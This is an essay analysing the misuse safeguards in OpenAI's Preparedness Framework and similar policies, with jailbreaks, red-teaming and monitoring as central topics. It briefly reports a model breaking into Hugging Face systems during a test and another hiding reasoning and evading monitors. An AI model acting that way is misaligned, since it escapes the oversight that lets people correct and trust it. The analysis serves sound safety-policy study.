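# Safeguards against malicious users in frontier AI preparedness frameworks: what they cover and what they leave to the developer

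## What preparedness frameworks are and which harms they guard against

A preparedness framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models and the protections it will have in place before releasing a model that has them. The name comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta a Frontier AI Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework.

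### Frontier models and the basic protections

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests some systems that only its staff will use, such as agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) that are much more capable than earlier ones.

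Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that store everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests. A developer can still monitor users and cut them off if it keeps the weights secret and sells access over the internet, but it loses that ability if it publishes the weights.

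Most protections against misuse rely on refusals, classifiers and red-teaming. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. Classifiers are separate detectors, often smaller models, that check requests and answers for signs of danger and can block them or pass them to a human reviewer. In red-teaming, people or, increasingly, other models attack the system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. For its 2024 model GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

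### Why developers publish these policies

Developers first adopted preparedness frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with the original proposal for "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer ties its precautions to what its models can do. The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), sets out the company's process for tracking, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. Developers also made voluntary safety commitments at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and OpenAI (2025) cited its framework when reporting its progress before the next summit, in Paris.

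The policies have come to resemble each other. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across them, including conditions for halting development, tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities, and a procedure for revising the policy. METR also notes that each policy reflects its own approach to risk. Some of the similarity comes from borrowing. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

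Developers now also have a legal reason to write these frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for developers to document how they manage the most serious risks. OpenAI addresses both in a second document, which sets a lower threshold for harm than its Preparedness Framework.

### Severe harm and the Tracked Categories

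OpenAI's Preparedness Framework centers on "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately chose this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

A capability that might lead to severe harm does not automatically come under the framework's full machinery. OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, which it measures for each covered release, only if the risk meets five criteria:

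- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the bar above.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
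- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Because the 2021 date falls before the release of ChatGPT, a dangerous capability can still count as "new" even if last year's chatbot already had some of it. The last criterion, by contrast, excludes harms that build up slowly enough for society to respond.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The third has little to do with misuse, and at its lower threshold OpenAI requires only security controls, which protect the model and the company's systems against intruders and theft. Safeguards against malicious users apply to the first two areas.

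### High and Critical

For each category OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. One with Critical capability opens a route with no ready precedent. In plainer words than OpenAI's, the thresholds for biology and cybersecurity come to this:

| | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools and equipment attached, makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
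| Cybersecurity | Removes what keeps attackers from working at scale, by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a bare statement of the goal |

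Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Version 2 does not specify the Critical safeguards, but OpenAI wrote that for every category it would halt further development until it had specified them.

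Both thresholds describe what the model can do with its protections off. OpenAI measures this by testing a version that rarely refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to get at the same abilities. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include checks of whether the model can help with laboratory troubleshooting.

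### Two routes to harm, and two examples of misuse

A dangerous capability can lead to harm in two main ways, and OpenAI selects separate safeguards for each. A malicious user may deliberately use the model to cause severe harm, or a misaligned model may cause it through its own actions, against what its developer or user intended. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that they will not get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access will not abuse it. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the protections around its GPT-6 Astra model, uses the same division.

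One of OpenAI's two examples of malicious use is professional hackers who automate and scale up their cyberattacks. These hackers are already skilled, and the model lets them carry out more attacks. The example uses almost the same wording as the High threshold for cybersecurity, where OpenAI worries that a flood of familiar attacks could be enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The model would reach the Critical threshold if hackers could give it a goal and let it find its own way into hardened systems.

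The other example, terrorists who consult a model to debug the development of a biological weapon, also belongs to High, where the risk OpenAI describes is more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents. This example fits less neatly because "terrorists" doesn't specify how much the people already know. OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives to novices, and Critical by the help it gives to experts trying to create something new, which it says could potentially cause millions of deaths. Trained people who want help with a known agent fit neither description well. OpenAI's later document for regulators places a model that merely "lowers barriers to experts" in the tier below the one that matches High. This gap matters little once a model has crossed the High threshold on other grounds, since the safeguards then apply to experts as well. It matters for a model just below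 the threshold, which could be of real use to a competent group but wouldn't require High safeguards.

### What falls outside

Most misuse of AI is far less severe than the harms the framework covers. Its definition of severe harm excludes, for example, a fraud ring that empties a few thousand bank accounts with a chatbot's help, or a ransomware attack that closes a hospital and kills a dozen patients. OpenAI handles such cases through its other rules and protections, which it stresses cover many less severe harms. The boundary is less sharp than the figures make it seem, though, because the definition does not limit the count to a single event, and the High threshold for cybersecurity is largely about the combined harm from many ordinary attacks.

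In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its preparedness framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need societal solutions and that persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria, which use a specific definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied the change, assigned the subject to the company's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

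The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He conceded that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but denied that this relieves the developer of responsibility. His best evidence is the first version's threshold for Critical persuasion, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. It is hard to see how such a model could fail the severity test. OpenAI would have had a stronger case if it had argued that nobody can yet measure this ability well, or that no existing model comes close to it. But those are reasons to study persuasion further, and OpenAI dropped it from the framework even as a subject of study.

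OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories, which cover areas where it sees potential for severe harm but which do not yet meet the five criteria. It argues that basic information about weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon takes extensive classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment. Nobody can therefore study the risk in full outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building such weapons, and tests whether they do, but the category has no threshold that would trigger the High or Critical requirements.

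### A lower bar for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices line up with the new laws. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. If the "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars in the older Preparedness Framework mean at least 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, its thresholds are about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. The comparison is inexact because the Preparedness Framework also counts grave injuries and doesn't limit the harm to a single incident.

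The list of risks is also longer. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, in which OpenAI includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI had dropped this subject from another of its policies a year earlier, in 2025.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of capability for each of the main risks. The second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the definitions of High and Critical nearly verbatim, and those for cyber offence follow them closely. OpenAI has therefore lowered the amount of harm that counts without lowering the capability at which a model enters the upper tiers. It has not worked out tiers for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. It also lists nuclear and radiological risks, but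 with the same explanation of why it cannot fully study them.

The newer document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI described as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

### Which version is in force

OpenAI issued the first version, labelled Beta, on 18 December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. Besides the changes to persuasion and nuclear risks, version 2 removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which had not been used in practice. It also added the five criteria and the Safeguards Report, an internal document that matches each route to severe harm with the protections against it.

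OpenAI is preparing a third version of its framework. On 18 August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. That date fits the framework's general idea better than its rules on misuse, because OpenAI's change log lists the safeguard guidelines for each risk and the Safeguards Reports as new in April 2025.

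Version 2 had no known successor by 1 December 2026, so it remains in force. OpenAI still uses version 2's thresholds. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes new processes that go beyond the text of version 2, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

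OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. It has since rated two models Critical, Astra in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November, although the framework does not yet specify what Critical safeguards are.

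## The case for letting the developer choose the safeguards

OpenAI has not specified safeguards for Critical models. For High models, Appendix C.1 of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework describes possible safeguards against malicious users, but OpenAI warns that these "should not be construed as a definitive or comprehensive list". The company commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and to a procedure for achieving this, but it chooses the safeguards itself.

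A good argument for letting the developer choose is that people outside the company have little reason to care whether a refusal, a detector or an identity check stops a terrorist, as long as something does. A developer could install every measure on a compulsory list and still release a model that helps terrorists, because the measures suited a different product or no longer worked. OpenAI instead makes release depend on evidence about the specific ways a particular model, in the form it would be released, could lead to severe harm.

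### From routes to safeguards

OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has. It then goes through three steps:

1. List the plausible ways in which the severe harm could come about in the proposed deployment.
2. For each of these routes, identify safeguards that would address it, whether they already exist or OpenAI still has to build them.
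3. For each safeguard, choose a way to measure its efficacy and a threshold that it has to reach.

The list of routes to misuse depends on how a model is deployed, so the same model can have several lists. Users of a chat service cannot retrain the model, so OpenAI can leave retraining off the list until it offers fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. If OpenAI later enables fine-tuning or releases the weights, the framework covers the model again whenever the existing Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies.

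The measure and the threshold keep OpenAI from counting a safeguard merely because it exists. For a classifier that detects questions about biological weapons, the measure might be the share of dangerous questions it catches when red-teamers try to evade it, and the threshold might be the lowest share OpenAI would accept.

All of this goes into the Safeguards Report, along with how well the safeguards work, an assessment of the residual risk (the risk that remains with them in place) and any important limitations of the information. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, relies on the report when it recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across releases, so most releases may need little new testing, but the evidence for reused safeguards could become outdated. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also documents the foreseeable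 conditions in which its justification for accepting a model's risks might stop holding, which should help if someone checks those conditions later.

The process depends on the list of routes, because a developer won't select a safeguard for a route it hasn't thought of. OpenAI has already made a mistake of this kind. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That model acted on its own during a test, so the case provides little direct evidence about malicious users. But a developer that misjudges a model's abilities will also misjudge what a malicious user can do with them. OpenAI's remedy in version 2 is to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

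### Robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access

Each safeguard against malicious users supports one of three claims. The table lists the safeguards and checks that OpenAI suggests for models with High capability.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Possible safeguards | Possible checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Training the model to refuse or to give low-risk answers; removing dangerous knowledge; editing the model's internal activity as it runs; making it resistant to jailbreaks | Automated and expert red-teaming, scored by success for the resources spent; how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier deployments; jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
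| Usage monitoring | Detectors and staff stop misuse, within an acceptable time, before it reaches an unacceptable scale of harm | Detectors for harmful requests, answers and patterns of use; automatic blocking and human review; more investigators with better tools; bans; channels to law enforcement | Red-teaming of each detector and review process; response times of the human teams; time taken to fix a newly known jailbreak; red-teamers' success at opening many accounts unnoticed |
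| Trust-based access | The people who get the capability will not use it for severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups; established customer relationships; identity checks; policies that reserve higher capabilities for trusted users; different limits for different users | Gradual release, with careful monitoring for abuse |

Robustness safeguards differ in how deeply they change the model. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and trains it to withhold the answer. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to erase the knowledge afterwards (unlearning). Activation steering changes the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. OpenAI proposes to score red-teamers by what they achieve relative to the resources they use. This is more useful than a pass-or-fail test, which would count a jailbreak that takes a skilled team three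 months the same as one that takes a teenager an afternoon, even though the first is a much smaller problem.

Usage monitoring covers the case in which a model "does not refuse and provides assistance". It therefore allows for some failures of refusal, provided that OpenAI catches the user in time. The checks for detectors include recall, the share of real misuse that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Precision matters because severe misuse is rare. If one request in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, then out of 100 million requests it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. These figures are invented, but they show how even a good detector can overwhelm a small team,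 and so why OpenAI lists investigators and their tools alongside the detectors.

Trust-based access has the least evidence of the three. OpenAI names only one check for it, gradual release with monitoring, which repeats the first safeguard on its list. This is partly unavoidable, since no laboratory test can establish how a customer will behave next year. But OpenAI has to judge the safeguards sufficient before deployment, and this check takes place during deployment. Starting with a small group limits the damage from misjudging a member, but only if no member could cause severe harm alone.

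*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a later survey published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, suggests that OpenAI did not miss any large family of safeguards. It covers five practices. Two of them, filtering the training data and applying techniques after the main training, support robustness. Monitoring and access control match OpenAI's other two claims. The fifth, evaluation before deployment, informs the decision to release a model, and OpenAI deals with it elsewhere in the framework. The survey describes what frontier developers, including OpenAI, already do, which weakens the match as evidence.

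### When one claim is enough

OpenAI considers misuse sufficiently covered if it can establish that one or more of the three claims sufficiently address every plausible known route to severe harm. A single claim can be enough for a route, but OpenAI cannot release the model if even one of these routes is left unaddressed. The rule does not require OpenAI to address routes that it does not know about or considers implausible.

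Accepting a single claim may look careless, because one layer of protection can easily fail. Suppose that refusals let through one dangerous request in 20, and that monitoring misses one in ten of those. Together they let through one in 200, a tenth as many as refusals alone. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently. They may not, because a disguised request that gets past refusals could also get past monitoring, but a second layer will usually still help.

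Requiring all three claims is a problem because they sometimes conflict. A security researcher who tests a hospital's network for weaknesses needs help that OpenAI would refuse a stranger. If OpenAI gives vetted researchers that help, it deliberately gives up robustness for them and must rely on trust and monitoring. Requiring robustness on every route would prohibit this kind of access, even where the access makes hospitals safer.

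In practice OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards, though a developer could satisfy the rule with much less. When it published version 2, OpenAI described the Safeguards Reports as consistent with its principle of "defense in depth", meaning that protections should overlap so that one can fail safely. For cyber misuse of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse, and at first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers.

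### A biological weapon as a worked example

OpenAI does not apply its own process to its example of terrorists and a biological weapon, but the definitions of the claims make that possible. If OpenAI planned to offer a model with High biological capability as a public chat service and let some business customers fine-tune it, at least four routes would belong on the list.

The simplest case is one person with one account who asks for help with the work. Robustness is the natural safeguard. OpenAI could train the model to refuse, remove dangerous knowledge from it, and pay biologists and jailbreak specialists to attack the result. It might then measure how many hours a team needs to get a usable answer, and set the threshold at a number it considers beyond the reach of the malicious users it has in mind.

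Monitoring would back this up, but it works less well for biology than for hacking. A ban can end a hacking campaign partway through if the hackers need the model for each new target, but a terrorist who has already copied out the answer keeps it. OpenAI can't arrest anyone, so it would then have to rely on someone else to stop the attack. OpenAI lists channels to law enforcement last among its monitoring safeguards, but they may matter more than a ban for preventing biological attacks.

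A more careful person might spread the questions over many accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming. Refusals help less here because each conversation may contain nothing worth refusing, so usage monitoring becomes the main safeguard. OpenAI wants its detectors to cover aggregate patterns of use as well as single requests, and it suggests having red-teamers try to open a certain number of accounts without detection. Identity checks, which OpenAI lists under trust-based access, also help here because they can show that several accounts belong to one person, whether or not that person is trustworthy. While preparing Astra, OpenAI worked on its safeguards' ability to use context across conversations to catch cyber misuse.

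A customer with fine-tuning access could train the model to refuse less, so OpenAI's tests of the original model would no longer support a claim of robustness. The main answer is trust-based access. OpenAI lists fine-tuning among the conditions that can vary by user, and can withhold it from anyone it has not vetted. It can also keep monitoring the altered model as long as that model runs on its servers. But a customer is often an organisation, and OpenAI might have good reason to trust a university laboratory while knowing nothing about the student who uses its account.

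None of the three claims holds against someone who steals the weights, because refusals and monitoring no longer work and the thief was never a customer OpenAI could vet. Removing dangerous knowledge is the only safeguard on the robustness list likely to help after a theft, though the thief could try to train that knowledge back into the model. Theft therefore falls under security controls, which OpenAI selects by a similar method but describes separately in Appendix C.3.

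OpenAI is much firmer about preventing model theft than about preventing misuse. It says it "will require" security practices for models with High capability, including strict limits on access to the models, several layers of defence, round-the-clock incident response staff, and independent audits. The security industry has spent decades developing such practices, and OpenAI aligns its own with established standards such as ISO 27001. It has no comparable standard to follow for stopping jailbreaks, and it says that many of the techniques across its illustrative safeguards need further research. This contrast is one of the better arguments for giving developers discretion over misuse safeguards, but it also supports ending that discretion once the field has matured.

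### What the framework leaves open

To apply the process to the biological example, OpenAI would have to settle five matters that it leaves open in version 2:

- Which claim to rely on. OpenAI may answer the lone user with refusals, with monitoring or with both, and nothing in the text ranks the claims.
- The efficacy threshold. OpenAI promises a threshold for each safeguard but publishes none. It reported, for instance, that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in *Path to Astra* it did not state what score it had required.
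- The "unacceptable scale" of harm that monitoring must prevent. It presumably lies below the thousands of deaths that define severe harm, since a safeguard that acts only at that point has failed. OpenAI does not give a figure, or say whether the scale differs between hacking and biology.
- The "acceptable time frame" for detection and enforcement. It could be minutes for an automated cyberattack and longer for a slow laboratory project.
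- Who counts as trustworthy. OpenAI mentions customer relationships and identity checks, but an identity check shows who somebody is and leaves open what they intend.

Some of these gaps would be hard to fill in a general document, because an acceptable time frame depends on the attack and a detector's threshold depends on how many people are available to review its alarms. But a developer can publish a number for one setting without fixing it for all, as OpenAI did in August 2026 for monitoring its own models in training and testing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Those figures apply to misaligned models inside the company, where OpenAI controls every machine, so they do not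 transfer directly to customers.

OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising a risk when it announced version 2. The procedural requirements did become stronger, since the company now has to name the routes, the safeguards and the measures. But OpenAI says little in version 2 about how sure it must be that a risk has been sufficiently minimised, so a critic concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment".

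### Why OpenAI stopped rerunning its capability tests

OpenAI used to check its safeguards in a simpler way, by running the same capability tests before and after adding them. In version 2, it called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. OpenAI does not explain the flaw, but at least two problems are easy to see.

A capability test does not include attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the questions in a weapons test before refusal training and 5 per cent afterwards. The drop shows that the model refuses the questions as the testers wrote them. If a jailbreak brings the score back up to 75 per cent, OpenAI has learned almost nothing from the 5 per cent score about the risk from a determined terrorist, who would use the jailbreak.

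The other problem is that the test covers only the model. Bans, human review and identity checks act on users and their accounts, so they could work without changing the score. A high score for vetted researchers would not indicate failure, because OpenAI wants them to get useful answers. A company that judged safeguards by this test would have a reason to prefer refusals to all other safeguards, whether or not refusals gave the best protection.

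The change made the evidence harder to interpret and compare. A repeated test gives before and after results on the same scale, which outsiders can understand and compare across models. Red-team hours, response times and detection rates have no common scale, so somebody has to judge what they show together. OpenAI accepted more reliance on judgement in exchange for evidence that bears more directly on misuse.

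### The reasons for discretion

OpenAI does not set out its reasons for flexibility in one place, but its policies and later actions suggest five.

The first argument, and probably the strongest, is that deployments differ. The same model may reach the public through a chat service, businesses through their own software, vetted specialists with fewer refusals, and OpenAI's employees with access to internal systems. Each group could do different kinds of damage, so OpenAI tailors its safeguards to a model's capability and how the model is released. In its November 2026 account of its safety processes, OpenAI says it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models reach more people. Safeguards can also vary between users of one service. With Astra, OpenAI refused a broader range of risky requests from accounts it assessed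 as higher risk. A single compulsory level of refusal would have been too strict for most of these users or too lenient for the rest.

Adversaries also adapt, so a fixed set of tests becomes easier to pass as developers train against it and attackers move on to other methods. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra, the company retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attacking models. Retesting alone would have shown only that Astra resists older attacks. In Version 2, OpenAI likewise replaced its safety drills with continuous red-teaming, and suggested the time it takes to fix a new jailbreak as a measure of efficacy.

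Sometimes a developer has to react within days. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before, from tests over the past few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI then added a requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It could not have moved so fast if a regulator or standards body had to approve each new safeguard. This supports letting developers add safeguards quickly. It is a much weaker reason to let them remove safeguards quickly, since a developer that wants to loosen its safeguards can usually wait for somebody to check.

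Safeguard techniques also become dated quickly, as OpenAI's own list shows. Version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, proposed monitoring users with auxiliary models trained to detect harmful tasks and jailbreak attempts. For GPT-5.6, in 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity and are not among the monitoring safeguards in version 2. Other methods may become less effective over time. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. That finding concerns the monitoring of misaligned models, but it shows how a rule that named one technique could remain in force after the technique stopped being useful.

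The British government's AI Security Institute (2026) takes a similar view of the pace of change in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It wrote in October that AI capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk. It also said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements, but wanted to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. This supports OpenAI's position for now, but hardly as a permanent arrangement. The fact that techniques become outdated is a good reason to let OpenAI choose its tools, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the standard they must meet. A rule could set the number of hours for which a model must resist a skilled red team, and let developers meet it with whatever techniques work at the time.

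The last reason is that published detail can help attackers. If OpenAI announced how many suspicious requests trigger a human review, a malicious user would know to stay below that number. OpenAI comes closest to making this argument in its disclosure rules, where it promises to publish information about the safeguards on models above the High threshold but reserves the right to redact or summarise it to protect safety or intellectual property. The concern is reasonable for a detector's settings, but less convincing for broader facts, such as how long skilled red-teamers needed to break the model, from which an attacker would learn little about how to do it. It also does not justify withholding anything from outside testers who agree to keep it confidential. OpenAI says it may seek out such testers, particularly for High models, but commits to using them only if it decides that a deployment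 warrants it and high-quality testing is available.

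## The case for fixed and binding safeguards

If a developer chooses its own safeguards and judges whether they are good enough, its policy commits it to little more than using its own judgement. Critics of OpenAI's framework want the standard to be fixed, so that the company writes down, before a model exists, how much protection that model will need. They also want it to be binding, so that somebody can stop a release that falls short. A policy can have one quality without the other. A company may publish an exact standard and later drop it, or a law may force a company to obey a policy it wrote itself.

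### Why the timing matters

Before a model exists, nobody knows how it will score, so a developer has little reason to set a low pass mark. Once the model is built, the developer has more reason to set one, because it has spent the money, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 per cent in the cyber jailbreak tests would have passed a mark of 90 per cent and failed one of 95. Without a published mark, outsiders can't tell whether that result was good or disappointing.

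Safeguards also cost money for as long as they run. The Next Web put the overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 at about 20 per cent of compute. An expense of that size gives a company a constant reason to decide that slightly less monitoring is enough.

An exact rule also makes failures visible. In October 2024, after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic compared its conduct with the text, and its policy page still lists the results (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of capability tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to give the safety margin the policy called for. Nobody could draw up such a list for a duty to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But the review also shows what developers dislike about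 exact rules. Anthropic said the extra three days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

OpenAI's treatment of Critical models is the best argument for setting the safeguards standard early. In April 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned that safeguards for Critical models, and any pause in development, had to come before a model reached that level. OpenAI rated two models Critical in 2026 without having added a safeguards standard for that level to its framework.

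Developers reply that they don't yet know enough to be specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February 2026, says the company cannot give highly specific detail in advance about the tests that will show a model is dangerous or the safeguards it will then need. This is a fair point, since a standard set two years early might measure the wrong thing. But it only shows that developers need to be able to revise their standards, which they could still do in public and before they test the model.

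### How much protection is enough

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's central rule, "sufficiently minimizing" the risk, applies equally to slightly and extremely dangerous models, so it doesn't specify what High capability in particular requires. He considered OpenAI's suggested misuse safeguards "fine directions", but could not tell how confident OpenAI has to be that they work.

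Stein-Perlman found a similar gap in the High threshold for biology, which a model meets if it gives novices meaningful help. He asked whether this means 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic technical training, 0.01 per cent would be 100 people.

Another objection is that OpenAI can rely on a single claim for each route to harm. Stein-Perlman complained that "an unspecified subset of these claims would suffice", but he was discussing the safeguards against misaligned models, where he thought some of the claims were confused or unrealistic. The rule for malicious users has the same form, but he called the suggested ways of preventing misuse valid. This makes sense, because a single claim is enough if it is true. If nobody can get dangerous help out of a model, it doesn't matter whether its users are trustworthy. Relying on a single claim is dangerous when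 the evidence for it is weak, so this objection depends largely on the missing level of assurance.

Stein-Perlman doubted that the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments is good evidence of robustness. A low number is a poor guide to what a sophisticated team could do to a new model. He thought this count might be useful if a developer could tolerate a few successful misusers but not a hundred, though for a biological weapon even one success may be too many.

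Mowshowitz was more pessimistic about the safeguards themselves. He accepted that stronger versions of familiar protections, combined with identity checks and perhaps a limited release, would make misuse much harder. But he argued that nobody knows how to make such defences robust, and that they probably only delay misuse, especially for a model well above the High threshold. If he is right, a fixed standard would help only if it were strict enough to keep some models off the market.

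Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI defends only against dangers it can describe in advance. The first version of the framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", while version 2 relies on revising the framework once a new danger becomes known. Stein-Perlman welcomed the category's removal because he thought it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. His position is more convincing for malicious users, who mostly pursue aims that experts can anticipate. Mowshowitz accepts that listing dangers can work for models that do nothing humans can't foresee. His objection is stronger for a model more capable than the people who wrote the list.

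In its November 2026 account of its safety processes, OpenAI says that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This partly answers the worry about relying on one claim, but OpenAI still doesn't say what "sufficient" means. Stein-Perlman offers a better defence of OpenAI's position. He argues that misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that a company serves over the internet, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can withdraw the model when it notices. This is more reassuring for hacking than for biology, where a response may come too late.

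### Whether anyone has to obey

A framework could be precise and still leave its developer free to ignore it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much version 2 obliges OpenAI to do. It uses a method from affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible for its users. The paper labels clauses of the framework by what they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse. In these terms, a road sign requests that drivers slow down, while a locked gate refuses to let them through. The paper applies the labels to the three parties that make the decisions: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

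Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework guarantees no safeguards. It requests that the advisory group recommend safeguards for High and Critical models, but allows the leadership to reject the recommendations. The leadership also appoints the group's members, sets the resources for the work, and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions and the board may reverse them, but Coggins and colleagues count this as a request too.

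Part of this conclusion follows from how they define a demand on their scale, as something nobody can work around. They reason that the framework can't make a demand because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that test no written policy could, however strictly worded. They are also inconsistent, since they label the clause that stops the advisory group from blocking a decision as a refusal, although it is in the same PDF. The clauses do establish that only the board can overrule the leadership, and that nobody outside the company can insist on a safeguard.

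Coggins and colleagues doubt that OpenAI's board is an effective check, partly because they believe that the chief executive, Sam Altman, helps lead the safety committee. They cite the company's May 2024 announcement of the committee, but Altman left it that September, a year before their paper appeared. They also cite the board's failed attempt to hold Altman to account in 2023, which is better evidence.

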